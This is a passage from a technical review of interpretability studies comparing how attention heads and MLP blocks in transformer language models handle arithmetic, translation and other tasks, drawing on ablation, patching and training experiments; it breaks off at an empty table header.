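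Unlike the other studies, Zhang and colleagues also patched MLP blocks, which had much larger effects than heads. A head counted as important if patching it changed the correct word's logit by at least 1%. Patching an MLP block after layer 15 typically changed that logit by more than 5%, and patching the last block changed it by 70%. These results don't show that MLPs matter more than attention, because an MLP block has about as many weights as 64 heads, and the last block may just raise the logits of Chinese words in general. They validated only the heads by ablation, so we don't know how much accuracy the model would lose without each MLP block.

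The MLP blocks seem to play a similar role in translation to the one they play in arithmetic. In Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors entering and leaving each block with the output vectors for the source word and its translation. The inputs align little with the source word up to layer 14, strongly between layers 15 and 25, where important heads are active, and less towards the end. From layer 15 onwards, the blocks' outputs align increasingly with the translation. This suggests that heads deliver the source word and MLPs gradually turn it into the target word. However, the comparison is a form of the logit lens and has the same weakness, because an MLP block whose output aligns with the translation may only be strengthening an answer that is already there.

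The training experiments allow a rough comparison, for Chinese to English, between training more heads and training an MLP block with about as many weights. Going from 64 to 128 selected heads barely changed BLEU (21.3 and 21.1). Training the most important MLP block along with the 64 heads raised it from 21.3 to 21.8. Training all the MLP blocks with the heads raised it to 22.5, but lowered MMLU from 45.8 to 42.8. The differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues never trained MLP blocks without the heads. Still, once the most useful heads are being trained, it seems to help to add MLP blocks but not to add more heads.

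Translation can therefore fairly be called "attention-heavy" in the sense that it relies more on attention than a short addition problem does. The model has to attend to the source through most of its layers, return to it for every word, and use further heads to select the language and the task. But the label is misleading if it implies that attention does the translating, since the limited evidence on MLPs suggests otherwise. Testing this properly would require removing heads and MLP blocks from the same model on the same sentences.

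## Comparing several tasks inside the same model

No study seems to have measured both arithmetic and translation in one model with one method, so the contrast between them comes from two separate literatures. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched attention heads in GPT-J and found that 17 of its 448 heads produce 80% of the heads' combined effect on addition. Of the top 20 heads, 11 carry the two numbers, mostly to later MLP blocks; five carry the finished sum from MLP blocks to the output; and four do some of each. Most of these heads carry the content of the problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues' patching in Llama-2-7B identified heads whose output depends on the request to translate. Because the experiments used different models and prompts, a difference in their results may reflect those rather than the tasks.

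*Information Flow Routes* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. It scored the importance of heads and MLP blocks on several kinds of text, including addition, subtraction, code and non-English text. Different heads were important for addition, code and non-English text. The last MLP block mattered much less for non-English text than for the other kinds, which fits the contrast, but some MLP blocks had no importance for addition or subtraction. Predicting the next word of a French text also differs from translation, because there is no source sentence.

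*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked 50 heads that help a model produce output in a target language, then tested the model on maths word problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct fell from 60.7% to 2.5%, compared with 42.0% after masking 50 random heads. On the English problems alone, it fell from 73.2% to 2.8%, compared with 67.2% after random masking. Solving an English problem in English involves no change of language, so these heads must also do something necessary for maths, or for any long answer.

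Other studies compare several tasks in one model and test whether a component that matters for one task matters only for that task. They don't include translation, so they can't settle whether it differs from other tasks.

### Finding important heads with random knockouts

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied maths, code, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. For each ability, they looked for the five heads whose removal does the most damage. The obvious method is to zero every head in turn, leave out the one that mattered most, and repeat. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, that takes 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues instead zero random groups of heads and use regression to work out which heads caused the losses:

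$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the model's accuracy in $M$ runs, and $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros that records which heads were removed in each run. The unknown $x$ is the effect of removing each head, and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed. The first term penalises a poor fit, and the second penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This form of regression is called Lasso.

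Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has six heads and gets 80% of problems right when intact.

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 80% |
| 2 | C, D | 50% |
| 3 | E, F | 80% |
| 4 | A, C, E | 50% |

The simplest explanation is that removing C lowers the score by 30 points and removing the other heads has no effect. But four runs can't determine six effects, so other explanations fit equally well. For example, removing either A or D might lower the score by 30 points, if removing B raised it by 30 and cancelled the loss from A in run 1. The sizes of those effects add up to 90 points instead of 30, so the penalty rules that explanation out.

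To find the heads Llama-3.1-8B uses for maths, Bair and colleagues did 100 runs and removed about 20 heads in each, so they tested the removal of any given head only about twice. They measured accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and later tested the chosen heads on the full set. In one comparison, removing the five heads chosen from the 100 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48 points, and removing the five from the 5,120-test search lowered it by 55.

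The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Backup heads violate the second assumption. The regression treats their interactions with other heads as noise, so it may overlook a head that matters only when another is missing.

The table shows what happened when Bair and colleagues removed the five maths heads from each model. The losses are averages over three repetitions. The general tests are four benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

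| Model | GSM8K, intact | Points lost on GSM8K | Share of accuracy lost | Points lost on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its GSM8K score by only about six points, so the choice of heads matters. Replacing the five maths heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowers the score by 36 points. The maths results don't support Bair and colleagues' further conclusion that larger models concentrate their abilities more strongly in a few heads. The larger Llama models lose more points because they start with higher accuracy, and the share of accuracy lost falls with size. The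 Qwen models show no trend.

### Maths heads that deliver numbers

In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the damage comes from removing two heads, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15. Removing only these two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues point out that they match heads that earlier work found attending to the first and second numbers of a sum. This is consistent with the model needing them to deliver those numbers.

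Removing the heads found on GSM8K's word problems also cuts Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of bare arithmetic problems, from 85.3% to 25.1%. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads only lowers bare arithmetic accuracy from 51.7% to 49.7%, and separate runs on bare arithmetic found five entirely different heads. The smaller model's GSM8K heads presumably help it read the problem or write out the steps, so a drop on a maths benchmark doesn't always mean that a head contributes to arithmetic.

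Bair and colleagues locate abilities in "sparse sets of attention heads rather than individual neurons". Their experiments can't support that comparison, because they removed only heads and left every MLP block intact. A task's heads also aren't sufficient for it, since the models did quite poorly in preliminary tests that kept those heads and removed most of the others. Bair and colleagues take this to mean that other parts of the network do essential processing. The tests don't show which parts, because removing most of the heads also removes those that every task needs.

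### Universal heads

Bair and colleagues identified a few heads for several abilities, and call them universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B loses without each of its three universal heads. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Head removed | Bare arithmetic | Writing code (HumanEval) | Completing sentences (HellaSwag) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Rhyming |
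|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact accuracy) | 85.3% | 68.3% | 79.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Layer 0, head 31 | 2.6 | 68.3 | 32.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 49.3 | 44.8 | −0.8 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Removing either of the two heads in layer 1 leaves the model getting no arithmetic problems right, although each makes up only 0.1% of its attention heads. The failures look different from ordinary mistakes. Without head 29, the model often repeats one sentence over and over on GSM8K, and on one coding test it answers every question with the same prime-checking function. Head 31 in layer 0 attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker, so it may help set up the common pattern of heads attending to that marker.

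"Universal" is too strong a name, because head 31 in layer 1 has almost no effect on MMLU and none of the three heads matters for rhyming. Still, these heads show that a very large drop in arithmetic performance can come from a component that isn't specific to arithmetic.

Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from the candidates before measuring specificity, so part of the apparent specificity, seen in the small losses on general tests, comes from this selection. The general tests are also mostly multiple-choice. The published results don't show whether the maths heads also matter for code or for copying a number out of a text. If the maths heads deliver numbers, copying would be the more informative test.

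A head can also be specific to a format rather than a subject. Removing head 22 in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B lowers its MMLU score from 45.9% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge also falls to that level, while its maths and coding barely change. Bair and colleagues found such heads in the two smaller Llama models but not in Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that the heads handle knowledge questions in multiple-choice form.

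Other studies give mixed results on whether heads serve only one task. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* removed heads that perform one part of a logical deduction. In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, this lowered MMLU scores about as little as removing random heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B it did more harm. Brinton and colleagues found that removing ten translation heads made models slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in all eight languages tested. Removing random heads from the same layers had about as large an effect, so the only sign that the models use the translation heads for grammar is that performance fell in every language.

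### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani ran the broadest test of specificity, and they included MLPs. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

- Addition: "Compute: 47 + 63 =".
- Boolean logic: working out whether an expression such as "true and (false or true)" is true.
- Indirect objects: naming the person who received something.
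- Copying colours: a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage.
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge: multiple-choice science questions at two levels of difficulty.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit of the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. They ran both versions with each of two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

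Besides necessity and specificity, they measured consistency, the extent to which a model uses the same units for different examples of a task. With $S$ for the task's circuit, $C_i$ for the circuit of example $i$ and $n$ for the number of examples, the measure is

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If the model relies on 100 units to compute 47 + 63, and 80 of them also belong to the general addition circuit, reuse for that example is 80%.

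| Measure | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity (mean, in points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits consist of whole components, removing a task's own circuit damages the task hardly more than removing another task's circuit. RelP's average difference of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the difference is about 13 points. In the other three models it is between −1.0 and 1.1. When circuits consist of neurons, the difference is large with both methods. Li and Subramani found similar results when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

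Neuron circuits, however, are barely consistent across examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit belong to the circuit for the whole task, and almost none appear in 85% of the examples. For addition, the bag-of-heuristics account roughly predicts this, since different sums should use different neurons, so the low consistency may reflect how the model adds rather than a poor circuit.

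Li and Subramani also built circuits from learned features in Gemma 2 2B. These were about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size. For addition, reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features, so the choice of unit accounts for much of the inconsistency, at least in this model. On the other tasks, features were hardly more consistent than neurons.

The neuron circuits contain no attention heads because Li and Subramani divided only the MLPs into smaller units. These results therefore show that arithmetic has its own MLP neurons, but not whether it has its own attention heads. The absence of attention heads probably explains an exception among the six tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects doesn't change the model's accuracy on that task, which earlier work on GPT-2 small had traced to attention heads.

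### The shared core and the exception of addition

Component circuits lack specificity because the circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same components. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks share, on average, 56% of their combined components. In the Gemma models, some pairs of tasks have identical circuits.

The common part consists mostly of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads:

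- Head 10 in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text.
- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.
- Head 18 in layer 15 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and looks for whatever the task is about. In addition, 34% of its attention goes to the digits. In the indirect-object task, 47% goes to the names.

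A head like the last one delivers numbers in one task and names in another, so it could be necessary for arithmetic without being specific to it. Li and Subramani based this description of the head on attention patterns in 16 prompts per task, and did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

To test specificity more strictly, they kept only the components that appear in every example's circuit, roughly a third as many as before. They then compared tasks in pairs and separated the components that both tasks use from those that only one uses. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing a task's exclusive components hurt the other tasks at least about as much as its own. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

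Addition also stands out when circuits contain only the top 1% of components, because its circuit is specific in most of the models. In the Gemma models, this circuit consists of two MLP blocks, mostly from the last few layers. That fits the idea that MLPs do the arithmetic, but blocks so close to the output might be writing the answer rather than calculating it.

The same data let us compare how much each task relies on MLPs, using the same models and the same method (RelP). The table shows the percentage of each component circuit that consists of MLP blocks.

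| Model | Addition | Boolean logic | Indirect objects | Copying colours | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61 | 32 | 19 | 45 | 47 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 62 | 32 | 27 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53 | 33 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 56 | 38 | 37 | 25 | 45 | 46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34 | 26 | 26 | 18 | 35 | 39 |

Addition has the highest MLP share in four of the five models, and with integrated gradients it is also highest or tied in four of five. The two tasks that mainly require finding something in the prompt, indirect objects and copying colours, tend to have lower shares. This is probably the best single-method evidence for the arithmetic half of the contrast. Translation also depends on finding words in the prompt, so it might resemble those two tasks, but nobody has tested it the same way.

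The two scoring methods find largely different circuits, which weakens the evidence. For the same task, the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP share only 23% of their combined components and 16% of their combined neurons. The RelP component circuits are also only slightly more necessary than random sets of components, with a score of 0.11, so the shares in the table may describe components that matter little. Addition is again the most robust task, and the only one for which the two methods' neuron circuits overlap by more than 30%.

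The necessity scores for integrated gradients have a different problem. The random control set should have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but in Llama-3.2-3B the addition circuit includes every MLP block, so no such set exists in the rest of the model. In Gemma 2 2B the circuit includes 24 of the 26 blocks. The scores show that these models can't add without their MLPs, but it is unclear what else they mean.

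### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues found largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language in five models, which seems to be the opposite of Li and Subramani's conclusion about specificity. Two of the models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, appeared in both studies. Both studies also used integrated gradients, but Kisako and colleagues applied it to the connections between components and defined a task's circuit as its top 2.5% of connections.

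They designed ten tasks to separate what a model reads from what it has to do. One task was to calculate 2 × 1 + 3, and another was to calculate the same expression written in words. A third was to rewrite the digit version in words without calculating it. The language tasks included choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and naming the category that a word such as "roses" belongs to.

To test whether one task's circuit can do another task, they measured its faithfulness on the other task. The table shows some of the scores for Qwen3-8B. A score of 1 matches the intact model, and 0 matches the corrupted prompt.

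| Circuit from | Tested on calculating | Tested on spelling out | Tested on "is" or "are" | Tested on categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The calculating circuit is useless for agreement and almost useless for categories. It works well for sums written in words, scoring 0.53, so the circuits depend more on the required ability than on the form of the numbers. This supports Kisako and colleagues' conclusion.

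The separation is weaker in the other direction. The two language circuits score 0.24 and 0.29 on calculating, which is 40 to 48% of the calculating circuit's score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the category circuit reaches 59% of that circuit's score. Either arithmetic needs some connections that language tasks also use, or the logit difference between two numbers is easy to restore partially. The calculating circuit is also incomplete, since it recovers only 0.60 of the model's performance.

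Of these tasks, spelling out an expression is the closest to translation, because the model has to turn each symbol into a word and keep the order, without calculating anything. Its circuit scores 0.48 on calculating, or 80% of what the calculating circuit scores, which suggests considerable overlap between converting an expression and evaluating it. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit contains more connections than it needs. When they used the smallest circuit that scores 0.85 on its own task, less of its ability transferred. The main experiments also scored only the first word of the answer, which limits the comparison with translation. For 2 × 1 + 3 that word is "two", so the model has to do little more than find the first number.

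Kisako and colleagues caution that two circuits may share few connections but still depend on the same small group of very important ones, so low overlap doesn't prove that the circuits work independently. They didn't report how much of each circuit involves attention and how much involves MLPs.

### MLPs in sentence rewriting

MLPs appear to matter more than attention in rewriting sentences, as they do in arithmetic. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, studied how Llama-3-8B makes changes such as turning "The scientist discovered the formula" into "The formula was discovered by the scientist". After LoRA training, the model got 96.4% of single changes exactly right. Chen and colleagues zeroed each attention head and each MLP block separately and measured the drop in the probability of the word that marks the change. Summed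 over all layers, MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the drop and attention for 35%. The last third of the layers accounted for 38% of the total.

Rewriting a sentence resembles translating one, because the model has to carry over nearly every word from a source, often to a different place. The majority share for MLPs is therefore evidence against any simple rule that such tasks rely mainly on attention. But the measurement covers only the word that signals the new structure, such as "was", and choosing that word is a matter of grammar. Words the model has to fetch from the source, such as "scientist" and "formula", might depend more on attention.

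The percentages are hard to interpret because the effects of removing single components overlap. The baseline also depends on whether we count components or weights, since MLP blocks are 3% of the components in Llama-3-8B but hold about 80% of the weights in its layers. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement on an unrelated task, so MLPs might account for about 65% of any task.

### Why the conclusions differ

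Bair and colleagues find that components are specific to a task, and Kisako and colleagues also find separate circuits, but Li and Subramani find that components aren't task-specific. Li and Subramani attribute their results to granularity, arguing that whole components are too coarse to be specific to a task, while neurons are fine enough. This can't explain their disagreement with Bair and colleagues, who also studied whole attention heads. But the tests differ enormously in how much they disable.

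| Test | What the researchers disabled |
|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues, maths in Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 1,024 heads, no MLP blocks |
| Li and Subramani, components for addition in Llama-3.2-3B (integrated gradients) | 29 of 672 heads, all 28 MLP blocks |
| Li and Subramani, neurons for addition in Llama-3.2-3B (integrated gradients) | 916 of 229,376 MLP neurons, no heads |
| Kisako and colleagues, any task | 97.5% of connections, which still supply values from a similar prompt |
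| Chen and colleagues, sentence rewriting | One head or one MLP block at a time |

Removing the whole addition circuit couldn't have shown specificity, because a model without any MLP blocks will fail at every task. Removing 916 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, leaves far more of the model intact for other tasks. Size therefore accounts for part of the difference that Li and Subramani attribute to granularity. Their own results support this. Enlarging the neuron circuits from the top 10% to the top 30% for each example reduced the specificity gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points with integrated gradients and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Shrinking the component circuits to the top 1% made the addition circuit specific in most models.

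Size doesn't explain everything, because even in the stricter test with fewer components, the parts exclusive to one task weren't specific to it, except for addition. Bair and colleagues may have found specific heads partly because maths is unusually easy to separate from other abilities, though they report similar results for code, swearing and rhyming. They also searched for the heads whose removal does the most damage and then left out the universal ones, whereas Li and Subramani kept whatever scored highly.

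Granularity helps explain the results of Kisako and colleagues. Suppose two tasks use the same two MLP blocks, one feeding the other, but each task supplies the first block from a different head. The two circuits then share two of the four components involved, but only one of the three connections. Across a whole model, tasks can use mostly the same blocks and still have mostly different connections between them. The type of test also matters, because Kisako and colleagues let the rest of the model run on a similar prompt, whereas zeroing a component removes its output entirely. Zeroing a circuit is therefore more likely to damage unrelated tasks.

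The choice of method strongly affects which heads are identified as general-purpose. Bair and colleagues and Li and Subramani both examined versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and each found three such heads, with no overlap. The universal heads are in layers 0 and 1, and the heads in the shared core are in layers 4, 9 and 15. With integrated gradients, a head that does the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts scores zero, even if the model can't work without it. Random knockouts do detect such a head, but they attribute a failure at arithmetic to it as readily as to a head that carries the numbers.

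## Training experiments that shift work between attention and MLPs

Training experiments can test whether one component of a model could have done another's job. Researchers leave a component out before training starts, or they freeze it, keeping its weights at their random starting values while the rest of the model learns. Removing a component from a finished model shows only whether that model uses it, because the other components were trained with it in place.

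Freezing is the milder restriction. A frozen attention layer still mixes information from different positions, though in an arbitrary way, and a frozen MLP block still applies a nonlinear function to each vector. The rest of the model can learn to use both. If a model learns a task with its MLPs frozen, the MLPs didn't have to learn anything, but the model may still need them.

### Translation models with frozen or missing parts

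The older experiments used models built only for translation. In these models, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation, attending both to its own earlier words and to the encoder's output. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) trained such a model with 213 million weights on a million Turkish–English sentence pairs, then repeated the training with different parts frozen.

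The paper's subtitle is "Attention is mostly what you need", but in the abstract Bogoychev calls attention and MLPs equally important. The BLEU results give some support to both statements. The second column shows each part's share of the model's weights.

| Model | Attention / MLP weights | All trained | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen | Only attention trained | Only MLPs trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
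| Large | 35% / 47% | 24.3 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| Large, narrower MLPs | 45% / 18% | 23.2 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| Large, narrower attention | 6% / 69% | 23.4 | 22.1 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 30% / 40% | 23.9 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Small, Estonian–English | 14% / 39% | 24.2 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 15.2 |

In the large model, attention leads by less than a point, which means little with one score per setup. In the medium model it leads by more than two points, although it has fewer weights than the MLPs. When attention is very narrow, the MLPs matter more. If it is big enough, each part can apparently learn most of what the other normally would, but at least one of them has to be trained, since the large model scored 4.4 with both frozen.

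Bogoychev also trained the medium design as a language model, which predicts the next word of English news. Training only the MLPs gave a perplexity of 157, compared with 209 for training only attention (lower is better). In translation, training only attention had given the better result. This is a rare comparison of translation with another task by one method, and it fits the idea that translation relies more on attention. However, the language model has no encoder to attend to, so attention makes up only 18% of its weights, compared with 30% in the translation model.

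*One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) tested a harsher restriction by leaving out MLP blocks altogether. The model had 228 million weights and learned to translate English into German from 296 million sentence pairs.

| Change to the model | BLEU | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 100% |
| No MLPs in the decoder | 35.2 | 78% |
| No MLPs in the encoder | 34.7 | 78% |
| No MLPs at all | 33.5 | 56% |
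| One MLP block shared by all encoder layers, none in the decoder | 35.3 | 60% |
| The same, with the shared block widened to restore the original size | 36.5 | 100% |

A model with no MLPs lost only 2.1 points, so attention and the stored word vectors can provide most of the translation quality by themselves. This is plausible because a head's $W_V W_O$ matrix can change a vector as well as copy it. For instance, it could turn the vector for "cat" into something close to the vector for "chat". MLPs still help, since the best version has a very wide one, but the model doesn't need a separate MLP in every layer.

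The same study made layers share their attention weights, and BLEU fell to between 25.7 and 27.6 in four of the six combinations. It concludes that attention is less redundant than the MLPs. But BLEU fell this far only when the decoder's self-attention layers (those that attend to the translation so far) shared weights. Sharing only the attention to the source sentence lowered BLEU by 0.1 points. Sharing all three kinds of attention lowered it less than sharing only the decoder's two kinds, which suggests that some of the loss came from problems in training.

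These results are compatible with the large MLP effects that Zhang and colleagues found when Llama-2-7B translated single words. A general language model may use its MLPs for something that a dedicated translation model can learn to do with attention. Other tasks require the general model's MLPs anyway, so there is no reason for its training to keep translation out of them.

### Addition with random attention

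For addition, the equivalent test is to restrict what attention can learn and see whether the MLPs can compensate. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, did this in two ways. In one version, they froze the query and key matrices that produce the attention pattern, though the pattern still depended on the text. In the other, they replaced the pattern with a fixed random mixture that was the same for every input. Both versions still trained the matrices that determine what each position contributes.

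| Task | Normal model | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the value paired with a given key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |

Addition needs no learned attention pattern here, because the digits always appear in the same places. Even an arbitrary fixed mixture contains all of them, and the MLPs can learn to extract the answer from it. Retrieval does need one, because the position of the right value changes from one input to the next. A model with frozen MLPs still scored 100% on retrieval.

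Translation resembles the retrieval task because the word the model needs next depends on the sentence. Dong and colleagues didn't test translation, but their results suggest that it needs attention that can choose by content, while a sum in a fixed format doesn't. This difference would also explain why Llama-3-8B could solve bare sums but not word problems when researchers limited it to two layers of transfer.

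### Digit sums and carries

Other researchers trained small models normally and worked out how they divide addition between their parts. The question is often what it means to say that attention "adds". Suppose a head attends equally to two digits $a$ and $b$. Its output is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_a + x_b)\,W_V W_O$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the digits' vectors. If $x_a W_V W_O$ grows in proportion to $a$, the output is proportional to $a + b$, so in this sense a head can add. But the written digit of 7 + 5 is 2, and the carry is 1 only if the sum reaches 10. Both steps are nonlinear, and a head with a fixed attention pattern can't do them.

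*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) describes a hand-built transformer. One attention head adds two digits without the carry, and the MLP block combines the heads' provisional results into the final digit.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something similar in models that learned three-digit addition from examples. They have two layers, and six training runs from different random starts all reached perfect accuracy. Take 238 + 145:

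1. In the first layer, attention brings together the vectors of the digits in each column: 2 and 1, 3 and 4, 8 and 5. The layer's output then shows which columns reach 10, here only the last.
2. In the second layer, a head passes this information one column to the left, so the tens position receives the signal that a carry is coming.
3. The last MLP block adds the 1, turning 373 into 383.

The evidence for the third step is unusually clear. With the last MLP block zeroed, the models still got 89 to 99% of the digits right in columns that receive no carry, but at most 14% in columns that do. Nearly all the errors in the columns that receive a carry were too low by exactly 1. With the second-layer head zeroed instead, the models still added every carry that was due, but they often added one where none was due, in 42 to 69% of cases in the affected columns, with large differences between runs.

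Kruthoff calls this head a decision head. We could equally say that it moves a result to the column that needs it, since the first layer has already established which columns reach 10.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, give attention a larger part. They trained 44 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. These models write the answer from left to right, so they have to settle all the carries before the first digit. For 44444 + 55556, a carry in the last column passes through every other column. According to Quirke and colleagues, the addition models sort each pair of digits into three cases:

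$$\text{type}(a,b) = \begin{cases} \text{carry} & a+b \ge 10 \\ \text{carry only if one arrives} & a+b = 9 \\ \text{no carry} & a+b \le 8 \end{cases}$$

They then combine the cases from right to left. An earlier one-layer model by two of the same researchers, in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), couldn't follow a carry through three or more columns. It got about 1% of sums wrong, whereas the two-layer models almost never fail.

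Quirke and colleagues attribute the sorting and the digit sums to attention heads in the first layer, partly because ablating a head disrupts its subtask. But ablating a head that only delivered the two digits would also disrupt the subtask. Their map of one model also includes MLP blocks at most of the positions where the model prepares and outputs the answer. The disagreement with Kruthoff may therefore be mostly about how to describe a head that brings two digits together for an MLP to process.

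The small model in *Assign and Add* has the cleanest separation between attention and MLP work. To confirm that the model's last MLP block computes the answer, *Assign and Add* rebuilt the calculation from a few of the model's parts. It applied the second layer's $W_V W_O$ to each of the two numbers' vectors, added the results and fed the sum to the MLP block. This reduced model got 99.94% of modular additions right. Apart from this sum, the numbers don't interact before the MLP block, so the block must do the modular addition.

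### Sparse experts

All these results depend on the model's design, and using a mixture of experts (MoE) changes them noticeably. Many large language models use this design, which replaces each MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks one or a few of them for each token. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) tested whether this shifts some computation from the MLPs to attention.

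They trained one-layer transformers with four heads on three tasks. The main task was adding 7 to a three-digit number, with the digits reversed so that carries run in the order the model writes. For 593 + 7 = 600, the model reads 3, 9, 5 and writes 0, 0, 6, 0. The ordinary ("dense") MLP block has 256 neurons, and the MoE version splits the same number into four experts of 64. The two have about the same number of weights, but in the MoE version each token uses only a quarter of the neurons.

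Every version learned the task almost perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli then zeroed either attention or the MLP block and measured the share of digits that were still correct. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| MLP design | Attention zeroed | MLP zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| Dense, 64 neurons | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned router | 16.8% | 44.3% |
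| Four experts, frozen random router | 15.8% | 49.1% |

Without its MLP, the MoE model gets nearly four times as many digits right as the dense model. About 12 percentage points of the difference come from giving each token fewer neurons, since a narrow MLP without experts has that effect too. The other 21 points seem to come from dividing tokens among experts. When the router sent each token to two experts instead of one, accuracy without the MLP fell to 18.7%.

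Surprisingly, the shift towards attention was at least as large with the random router, whose choices never improve during training, as with the learned one. The shift therefore can't depend on experts learning sensible specialities under a trained router. But the results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 12.5 points for the learned router and 9.5 for the random one), so five runs of each are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two. Learned routing did help the models learn modular addition more quickly and reliably.

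Zeroing the MLP can understate what attention does in the dense model. Attention may fetch the right digits in a form that only the MLP can read, and the model would then fail without its MLP. Also, 56% of the digits in this task need no change, so a head that copied digits in a readable form could score 56% without doing any arithmetic. Two other results suggest that attention does more than copy. In the MoE model, attention gets at least 38% right in every position, including the units, where copying is always wrong. And in the intact models, attention supplies about 60% of the right answer's logit with MoE and about 40% with a dense MLP.

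Still, adding 7 is easy arithmetic. The units digit only requires a fixed table (0 becomes 7, 1 becomes 8, and so on), and a head's $W_V W_O$ can store this table as it could store word translations. Adding two numbers that both vary is harder. On modular addition, accuracy without the MLP was only 7.5% for the MoE model and 1.3% for the dense one. Even this small gap is doubtful, because two of the five dense models hadn't learned the task.

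Smithline and Mascioli also trained models with one part frozen, which shows what each part is able to do.

| MLP design | Part that could learn | Adding 7 | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
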